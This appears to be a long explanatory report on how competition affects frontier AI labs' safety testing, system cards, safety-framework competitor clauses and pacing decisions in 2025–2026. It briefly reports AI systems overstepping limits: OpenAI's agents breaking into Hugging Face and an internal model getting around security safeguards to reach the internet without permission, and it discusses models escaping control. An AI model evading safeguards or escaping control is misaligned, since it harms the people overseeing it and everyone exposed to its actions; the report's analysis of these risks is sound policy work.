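- The model scored 65.5% on a test of solving practical problems in virology laboratories, and xAI judged its overall knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry to be "sub-threshold". Expert virologists averaged about 22% when the test's designers gave them questions in their own specialities.
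- xAI presents the model's ability to help train its successors as a benefit to users, under the heading "R&D Enablement". OpenAI's safety framework treats the same kind of ability as a danger that can require extra safeguards.

In September, SpaceX released Grok 4.7 with new safeguards and claimed records on two tests of how well a model blocks malicious requests (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). One of these tests, HackerBench, is xAI's own, so that record is weaker evidence than an outside tester's result.

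It is less clear who does this work. xAI states on its undated *Trust & Safety* page that it "actively" hires safety researchers. It has also advertised for a manager of safety operations, but that job involved reviewing graphic content and would not necessarily include testing for dangerous capabilities. Engineers throughout the company could be running the tests, as Musk's reply implies. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw no meaningful safety team as of June, when they stopped collecting evidence. xAI has clearly restored some of its safety measures, but it has not shown that this includes its safety team.

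### Less time for testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. It cited eight people familiar with the company's testing. Testers had six months to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them recalled that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of the o3 model had less than a week. The sources attributed the change to competition. One person testing o3 said that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less, and now wanted models out faster because demand was higher.

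OpenAI answered that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested most thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation can run thousands of standard questions overnight, so the number of days alone is a poor measure of how much testing a model receives. Automation is less able to replace people who try one approach, learn from its failure and try another, which is how testers might find a capability after two months. METR, which tested o3 before its release, described its evaluation as relatively short and based on simple tools, and warned that the model might be capable of more than the results showed.

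An earlier case is more closely tied to a rival. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date, and that managers had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. The date suggests that OpenAI wanted to upstage Google. That is a weaker motive than the fear of permanently losing a race, but it could shorten testing just as much.

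The labs have not published regular figures that would show whether testing time has fallen further. Release counts give a rough indication. Tech Brew counted more than 20 model updates at OpenAI in the year to February 2026, or about one every two and a half weeks, and five major models at Anthropic. At that rate, OpenAI could have given each update six months of testing only by testing several at once, though a small update needs less testing than a new generation. A useful measurement would be how long testers had the version that was released to the public, because a lab can report weeks of testing done mostly on earlier versions.

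### Late and missing system cards

In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI released important models without publishing a system card the same day. The table shows some of these cases and two xAI releases from 2026.

| Model | Release | Date of first safety document | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No separate system card | – |
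| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None |

Google said it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experiment, although the public could already use it. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a system card because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI's argument is reasonable for a model weaker than those a company has already tested, but it lets the company decide which releases need a system card.

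A lab that publishes no safety document may still have tested its model. After the release of Grok 4, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested it for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results. Outsiders could not check what the tests covered or whether the results called for more safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, raised these questions and called the lack of reporting "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Both worked for competitors, so their criticism is also an example of the reputational pressure that a race to the top depends on. xAI published a model card six weeks after the release, though nobody has shown that it did so because of the criticism.

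xAI had already missed its own deadline in May 2025 for a final safety framework, according to Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*. It published one that August and soon released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that violated its terms, as Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported from company documents and the work of AI Lab Watch, which monitors labs' safety practices. This was a different failing from a late report, because xAI had tested the model and released it anyway.

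California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, has changed the incentives by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks and to publish a safety report by the time they release a new frontier model. xAI (2025) states in its framework, adopted two days before the law took effect, that it complies with the law. But the model card for Grok 4.5 is dated six days after the launch reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). xAI may have published the required information separately. It had not yet added the model to its consumer apps, though every user of the coding tool Cursor could choose it.

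xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has the same date as the model's release, but its changelog shows that five days later xAI corrected the results for hacking, self-harm and honesty and added new capability results. Correcting errors openly is good practice, but customers who relied on the card on the first day had inaccurate safety figures. A publication deadline does not ensure that a company has finished checking its work.

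### What is known about Chinese developers

Chinese regulators require companies to test public chatbots before release. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, mostly about what a chatbot might say, such as political subversion, discrimination and false information. DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Alibaba and Z.ai must therefore have someone to do this testing. It overlaps only partly with the tests for dangerous capabilities that the leading American labs describe, so it does not show whether a company has an internal team working on catastrophic risk.

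The companies have published some evidence of other safety work.

| Developer | Published or reported safety work | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Safety tests published with its 2025 article on the R1 model in *Nature*; an unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that it also tests for self-replication and cyberattacks | Size of any safety team, and the results of the unpublished tests |
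| Moonshot | Attempts to provoke harmful answers, reported in its 2025 paper on Kimi K2 | Whether it tests for dangerous capabilities, and who does so |
| Alibaba | Qwen3Guard, a set of models released in 2025 that detect harmful requests and answers | How many staff work on severe risks |
| Z.ai | "10+" technical safety staff, and a centre that works on filters and jailbreaks | Which dangers its staff test for |

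Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, also signed voluntary commitments in December 2024 to test their models and organise internally for safety. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework but had not done so by June 2026.

Outside tests show more about a lab's models than about its safety teams. In September 2025, a US government testing centre reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The US government treats DeepSeek as a strategic competitor, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. The result suggests that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak, but it doesn't show why. The company may employ too few safety staff, give their work little priority or have chosen not to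 restrict the model.

None of these four companies is known to have disbanded a safety team or abandoned a testing programme, so on present evidence they do not fit the race scenario. Competition may still explain why a company trying to catch up never builds a safety team, but showing this would require separate evidence.

### Safety work that has grown

Journalists are more likely to report that a lab has disbanded a safety team than that it has expanded one, so a list of news stories makes the industry look more uniformly negligent than it is. Google DeepMind reported in August 2024 that its AGI safety and alignment team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. The team had almost doubled in about twenty months, while OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in the same period. The figures do not show whether DeepMind's team grew faster than the rest of the company.

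OpenAI has also added to its safety work. In May 2025, it opened a public site for safety results that it updates between system cards, and in December it offered a salary of $555,000 for a new head of preparedness, who would oversee testing for severe risks and planning of safeguards. Anthropic's report on its Claude 3 models in March 2024 was about 40 pages long, and its report on Claude 4 in May 2025 was about 120. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results, which gave each company a check by outside experts.

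Longer reports can still contain bad news. According to Tech Brew, Anthropic's report on its newest model in February 2026 found an "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse", including some help with chemical weapons. Publishing this finding helps outsiders judge the risk, but Anthropic still released the model. In the same week, Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, resigned from the company and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Growth in staff and documents is therefore good evidence that a lab has not abandoned safety, but it does little to show whether its safety work is keeping up with its models.

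### Whether competition was the cause

The cases provide some ways to test whether a lab would have kept a safety measure under less competition, though nobody can observe this directly.

The shortened testing at OpenAI best fits the explanation that competition leads labs to cut safety measures. Several people involved named competition as the reason, and rivals had been catching up, with DeepSeek and Google both releasing strong reasoning models in the preceding three months. Four days after the Financial Times reported the shortened testing, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The race models also predict this kind of cut.

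Competition explains the end of the Superalignment team less well. OpenAI had led the field for more than a year, though Anthropic and Google had recently come close, and the team's research was not delaying any release. The team's demand for a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured did compete with products, so rivalry could have made managers less willing to provide it. But the team also fell apart after its leaders clashed with management. One of them, Sutskever, had helped remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, though Altman returned within days. Even less evidence links the two later disbandments to competition.

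Former xAI employees describe at least three motives. One told The Verge that the company was "stuck in the catch-up phase", and Musk said the reorganisation was meant to "improve speed of execution", as quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration*. Virginia's attorney general, who sued Musk's companies in November 2026, alleges that they removed safeguards to promote a "lagging product", according to Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (2026). The company replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when people misused the tool. Competition would explain all of this, but a leader who regards safety as censorship, or a manager who believes that AI will kill everyone whatever he does, might remove safeguards even if his company were far ahead.

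The measures xAI cut help to separate these motives. A company that only wanted to move faster would have most reason to drop slow tests and reviews. The "spicy mode" that Virginia's lawsuit describes took work to build and market, so it makes more sense as a way to attract users or as an expression of Musk's views than as a way to save time. Attracting users is still competition, but a rival's restraint would not necessarily have prevented the mode, because such a feature is most valuable when more careful companies refuse to offer it.

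In the summer of 2026, xAI still trailed the leaders on most of the coding tests it published, yet it was producing more safety documents and claiming stronger safeguards than a year earlier. Its competitive position alone can't explain that change. California's law, the lawsuits, SpaceX's stock market listing and a new emphasis on business customers may each have contributed. A lab that is behind can evidently restore some safety measures when others give it reasons to, which counts against the idea that trailing made the earlier cuts unavoidable.

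The leading labs all face roughly the same rivals but have treated their safety teams differently, so competition cannot fully explain the differences. It may still affect how much a particular leader's beliefs matter, because a careless executive in a close race may act on them within weeks, while one with a long lead has time to change course. Internal messages about deadlines, rival launches and requests for more testing would show whether competition or a leader's beliefs mattered more in a given decision, and Kim's lawsuit and the state cases could make some of xAI's messages public.

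## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

Several AI companies' safety frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones. Companies seldom explain why they shortened a test or moved a team, but these clauses show in advance how a lab may respond to a less careful competitor.

### How a framework is meant to bind

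In a safety framework, a company promises not to train or release a model that crosses a capability threshold until the required safeguard is in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model reaches "High" in biology if it can help someone with basic technical training create a known biological threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified which safeguards would be good enough.

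OpenAI's staff test the model, and the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, advises whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leaders decide and can reject the advice. California's law now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but a company can still rewrite its framework, so the main deterrent to breaking the promise is embarrassment.

A competitor clause allows a lab that promised to wait for a safeguard before releasing a model to release it without the safeguard and still keep its word, if a rival has behaved badly enough. To check whether the lab kept its commitment, outsiders have to judge the rival's safeguards as well as the lab's own, usually with less information than either company has.

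### Anthropic's exception becomes the rule

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has included an exception for careless rivals since its first version in September 2023. That version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer that was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangering the world. In that case, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards, but would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

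Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Few readers noticed a footnote beneath this firm promise. An Anthropic employee argued in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The employee conceded that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast".

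In February 2026, Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to separate the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry. It writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix still includes a duty to delay, but this covers only "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, and it depends on what the company knows about its competitors.

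| What Anthropic knows when it has such a model | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor that has one, or soon will, can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
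| Anything else, including that one competitor is careless | No duty to delay |

If Anthropic is three months ahead and needs five months to finish a safeguard, it must wait about three months and may then go ahead without it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities likewise takes only as much care as its lead allows. The leading labs are usually only a few months apart, so the duty to wait would rarely require a long delay.

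The appendix also says that if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay to do so.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April, it clarified that it remains free to pause in cases the appendix does not cover. It did so in November, when it postponed its next training run. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

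### OpenAI's clause and its four conditions

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release only models that scored "medium" or lower for risk after safeguards. The company added its competitor clause in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", it wrote in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The framework itself also covers a rival that has developed such a system but not released it. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must

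- rigorously confirm what the rival has done;
- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge the change publicly; and
- keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and provide evidence that they are.

OpenAI and Anthropic treat missing information about rivals in opposite ways. OpenAI's safeguards stay in force unless it can confirm that a rival is careless, while Anthropic's duty to delay applies only if it has good evidence that its rivals are either far behind or careful. This difference could matter more than anything else in the two texts, because labs often know little about one another's unreleased models and private tests. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

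A less noticeable passage in OpenAI's framework weakens the four conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and the safeguards on them. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore lead the group to judge OpenAI's existing safeguards sufficient, without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything.

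OpenAI may soon replace the April 2025 version of its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework as its Astra model approached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. When the company announced on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold, it still linked to the April 2025 version.

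### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is the vaguest of the five. The company said that some safeguards do much less good if only one developer adopts them. It described these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It did not promise to announce a change or to remain more careful than the least careful company.

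Meta's framework, also from February 2025, has a similar effect without a separate clause about rivals. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the risk. A model does not uniquely enable an attack if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, so a rival's careless release can keep a Meta model below the threshold.

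Some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds compare a model with the technology available in a fixed year, so a rival's later release can't change the comparison. OpenAI asks how much its model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A rival's release can still affect which safeguards each company requires.

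xAI's August 2025 framework set numerical limits, such as answering fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. It also allowed for releasing a model that failed a particular test if the expected benefits outweighed the risks, for instance because the model helped defenders against cyberattacks more than attackers. This gives managers much the same freedom as a competitor clause, but they need not point to a competitor to use it.

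| Framework | How a careless rival can change the promise | Main limit on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Removes the duty to delay a highly capable model | Extra reporting, and approval by the board and trustees |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Allows weaker safeguards against the same danger | Public notice, and staying more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | May affect whether the company adopts the safeguards | None stated |
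| Meta, February 2025 | Can keep a model below the threshold | The company's own assessment of what is "unique" |
| xAI, August 2025 | No explicit effect | The company's own weighing of risks and benefits |

### The argument about marginal risk

The companies argue that a careful lab may make the world less safe if it stops alone. Anthropic writes that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It would also lose influence, because Amodei argues that a leader's example has a stronger effect. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation.

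This reasoning is strongest if rivals would continue at full speed and the careful lab would use its position well. It is weaker if rivals respond to restraint. They do in Gan's model, where one lab slowing down alone still achieves about a quarter of the risk reduction of a common rule. The company making the argument also profits from its conclusion, so there is reason to ask for evidence that its staying at the front has improved rivals' safeguards.

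Companies often argue for these conditional commitments in terms of marginal risk, the danger their model adds to what other models already pose. Suppose the yearly chance of a terrorist attack using AI is 1% if all three leading labs have good filters, 5% if one lacks them, 5.5% if two lack them and 5.8% if all three do. The last lab to remove its filters adds only 0.3 percentage points, because terrorists could already use the other models. Once all three have removed them, each lab can truthfully say that restoring its own would reduce the risk by only 0.3 points, even though the labs together have raised it by 4.8 points.

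OpenAI's requirement that a change must not meaningfully increase overall risk would not prevent labs from relaxing their safeguards one after another. The first careless release adds most of the risk, so each later lab can relax its own safeguards and still pass the test. The test would be much harder to pass if each lab had to consider what would happen if every lab made the same change.

The marginal-risk argument is also weak when each lab adds a separate danger. A terrorist needs only one helpful model, so a second adds little risk, but each lab's model could separately escape control. If each has an independent 4% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is 4% with one lab, 7.8% with two and 11.5% with three. The third lab adds 3.7 points, so its rivals' carelessness does little to excuse its own. A competitor clause could therefore apply to misuse filters but not to safeguards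 against loss of control. OpenAI's clause, however, covers AI self-improvement as well as weapons, and Anthropic's duty to delay concerns models that might help build their own successors.

If the risk from the industry's models is high and Anthropic uses marginal risk as part of its case for continuing, it requires itself to publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of going ahead and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk is a major part of that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help oversee the company, must both approve.

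### Three labs that watch one another

Critics worry that if each lab's standard depends on the laxest rival's, standards can fall across the industry without most labs breaking a promise. Fortune (2025) reported this kind of criticism of OpenAI's clause the day after it appeared.

Suppose labs A, B and C each promise that their filters will block 90% of dangerous requests in a common test. Each promise has a clause that allows a lower standard if either of the other two labs falls short. C then releases a model that blocks only 50%, and A and B lower their standards as far as their clauses allow. Later, C repairs its filters and returns to 90%.

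| Clause at A and B | A, B and C after C's release | A, B and C after C's repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90, 90, 50 | 90, 90, 90 |
| May match the laxest rival | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 90 |
| Must stay at least one point above the laxest rival | 51, 51, 50 | 90, 90, 90 |
| May match the laxest rival, but never below 80 | 80, 80, 50 | 80, 80, 90 |

When labs A and B may match their least careful rival, a cut to 50% by lab C lowers all three. After C recovers, A and B can each justify staying at 50% by pointing to the other. C, now the only careful lab, may also return to 50% without breaking its commitment.

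Requiring A and B to stay slightly more protective than the laxest rival does little to limit how far they first lower their safeguards, but it prevents them from using each other as an excuse. Once C restores its safeguards, neither A nor B is more protective than every rival, so neither can still rely on its clause. This works only if the clause applies continuously. OpenAI's clause requires it to stay more protective than the rival, but does not mention restoring safeguards when the rival improves.

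A fixed floor limits the fall to 80% at A and B. It cannot restrain C unless it also binds C, so a law can do more than a promise. Anthropic has set itself a partial floor by promising to maintain or improve its current protections against known kinds of biological and chemical weapons whatever its rivals do. But this floor is voluntary and doesn't cover the more advanced dangers for which the company says it can give no guarantee.

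Standards can also fall even if every lab keeps its promises. Suppose the commitments of labs A, B and C let each one match its rivals, but each lab underestimates its rivals' filters by five percentage points because it hears about their failures and not their successful private tests. B and C are at 90%, but A believes they are at 85% and moves to 85%. B then believes A is at 80% and moves to 80%. C believes B is at 75% and moves to 75%. A now has a reason to go down to 70%, because it believes C is already there.

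Requiring A to publish its evidence before lowering any safeguard would stop this drift, since B and C could reply with their test results. The public notice is less useful if a rival such as C really has cut its safeguards. It helps if customers or regulators then press C to restore them, or if C would prefer that all three labs be careful and had misjudged the others' intentions. Otherwise, A's announcement mainly gives B proof that the clause letting B lower its own safeguards now applies.

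C could be a company that trails the frontier and has no safety framework. Some Chinese developers have published none, and Amodei estimates that their models rarely trail the American frontier by more than six to twelve months. Such a company could cross a dangerous threshold within about a year of the first American lab to do so. If it had published the model's weights, it could not repair the filters on downloaded copies, and A and B would permanently have an excuse to relax their own safeguards.

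### Whether any lab has used its clause

OpenAI would provide the clearest evidence if it publicly announced that it was lowering a safeguard because of a rival it named or described. For Anthropic, the clearest evidence would be a risk report in which the company called the industry's overall risk high and justified continuing on the basis of marginal risk. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so outsiders might learn of the decision long after the company made it. Google DeepMind could act on the wording of its commitment without announcing it. If a rival's release caused a Meta model to fall below the threshold, there would be no broken rule to report.

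No leading lab appears to have announced that it was using a competitor clause. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic also had little need to use such a clause, at least for automated research, because it concluded in its August risk report that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

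Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and *Path to Astra* explains that the company responded by requiring stronger safeguards. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, a substantial burden for a company in a close race. This is good evidence that a threshold can still affect a lab's behaviour, although OpenAI was rewriting the rules at the same time.

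Anthropic made the most important change so far by rewriting its framework, which a count of formally invoked clauses would miss. Rewriting a framework can change more than invoking a clause, and the company need not meet the clause's conditions. Anthropic dropped its broader promise to delay before any competitor had triggered the old exception, and said it did so because it expected careless competition. The revision therefore fits the race scenario as a weakened release condition, even though Anthropic kept its safety staff and added reporting duties. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, places more of the blame on the companies. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place", he told Axios, arguing that they should have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

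Other revisions have little to do with rivals. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders, saying that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risks in question. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework and left it to other policies. Both changes may have been sensible, but they show that a lab can narrow its commitments without mentioning a competitor.

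Anthropic's remaining duty to delay may soon be tested. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company told investors it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold requires AI to be a plausible cause of capabilities improving twice as fast as before. Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

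If one of those future models counts as highly capable, Anthropic will have to decide which situation in its appendix applies. OpenAI and Google are so close that Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a similar model. Without that evidence, it would have to delay only if it had strong evidence that every such competitor could contain the risk. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. It also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

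## Cases in which labs slowed down or accepted limits

Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed training in 2026, and six companies promised the White House that they would let outsiders audit their safety controls. A lab that asks for limits on everyone is acting as the simplest race models predict, since all the competitors could be better off if all of them were careful. It is harder to explain with these models why a lab would slow down alone and lose something by it, because in them no lab gives up speed on its own.

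### Anthropic's case for pacing

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in his September essay. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and he wanted every lab to act as if it had happened to them. METR's researchers later found evidence for the first reason. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, they estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

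Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to deceive or hack in any serious way and researchers could have learned little from them. Current models do show such faults, and he believes an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

He proposed three steps. First, each lab would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders from a body such as METR with roughly the access of an employee. They would examine training as well as finished models, report incidents and check that the company keeps its promises. Some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee in a similar way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. The third step would be an understanding with authoritarian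 governments, including China's.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, and Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had begun work. The evaluators could supply the quick, reliable information about rivals that firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to coordinate their pace, but only if other labs admit them too.

The November essay added proposals for legislation and some immediate measures. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safety and security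 measures caught up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research.

Anthropic's safety framework, which the company had loosened in February, did not require any of these measures. But Amodei wants the law to make every lab wait 60 to 90 days at first, four to six times as long as the wait he adopted. Assuming that he would adopt the longer wait if his rivals did, the difference is a rough measure of how much competition reduces Anthropic's caution.

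### How much time the measures buy

Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of its length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

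Both judgements can be right, because Anthropic has postponed one training run but not its research. It may lose weeks of sales from its next model while the methods behind more dangerous models improve almost as fast as before.

The 14-day wait would have more effect if Anthropic repeated it for each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Repeated waits can add up to a longer delay, but each adds less than its full length because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker.

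Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a stronger measure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also from the AI Futures Project. Labs would limit the share of their computing power they use for capability research and let an auditor verify the figures. In the paper's example, a lab starts with 64% of its computing power devoted to this research.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
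| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
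| 15% cap on computing power for capability research, from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement of AI | About a year |

These estimates all depend on one group's view of how AI progress works, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They are also uncertain, and Lifland describes the ranges around his medians as wide. But they would have to be off by a factor of more than a hundred for the pretraining delay to gain the year that Amodei says would make a large difference.

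Critics who think AI could kill everyone find the measures far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that the point of no return is six Claude generations away and that all progress stops during each wait. The 14-day rule would then delay that point by 84 days. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that outcome. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China, resuming slowly only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

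Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He writes, though, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He and the critics disagree partly about whether rivals would slow down if one lab stopped. The critics also put the risk much higher than Amodei does, and someone who expects a catastrophe has reason to stop even if stopping makes only a small difference.

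### What waiting has cost

The act of restraint that probably set Anthropic back most in 2026 was its delayed release of the Mythos models, which came before the pacing essays. The company had the first models in February but released them generally only in June, after it had built stronger safeguards against cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*). Before June, Anthropic shared them only with a limited set of cyber-defence partners. Amodei estimates that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic judged that a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. On that measure, Anthropic had withheld Mythos from general release for about half the time a competitor took to nearly match it.

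An earlier case may have involved a larger sacrifice. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. Claude came out in March 2023, so Anthropic probably had a usable chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI then won a very large lead among consumers. Nobody can know how Claude would have done if it had come out first, but the delay is good evidence that Anthropic was not interested only in being first.

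Caution can also lose customers. Amodei says that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this to promote their own models. If so, the filters are evidence of restraint, but they also suggest that some buyers prefer a model that refuses less.

All these examples come from a chief executive defending his record against Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, who had criticised the company's response to a backlash over its leaked AI safety bill. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, but thinks that at other times it does not, and that in some cases circumstances left it little choice. These examples also cannot show how often the company faced a similar choice and took the profitable option.

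Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the pretraining delay, only eleven days after it went public, so investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Part of the rise may have been a recovery, because the shares had fallen below the offer price of $83 the week before, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Even so, a newly listed company announced a delay for safety without its shares collapsing, which weakens the claim that investors would never allow one.

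### How rivals responded

OpenAI had already delayed training of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and accessed the internet without permission. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, adds that both companies acknowledge that such delays hurt them competitively. OpenAI's delay came first, so OpenAI did not copy Anthropic's November decision, but it may have influenced it.

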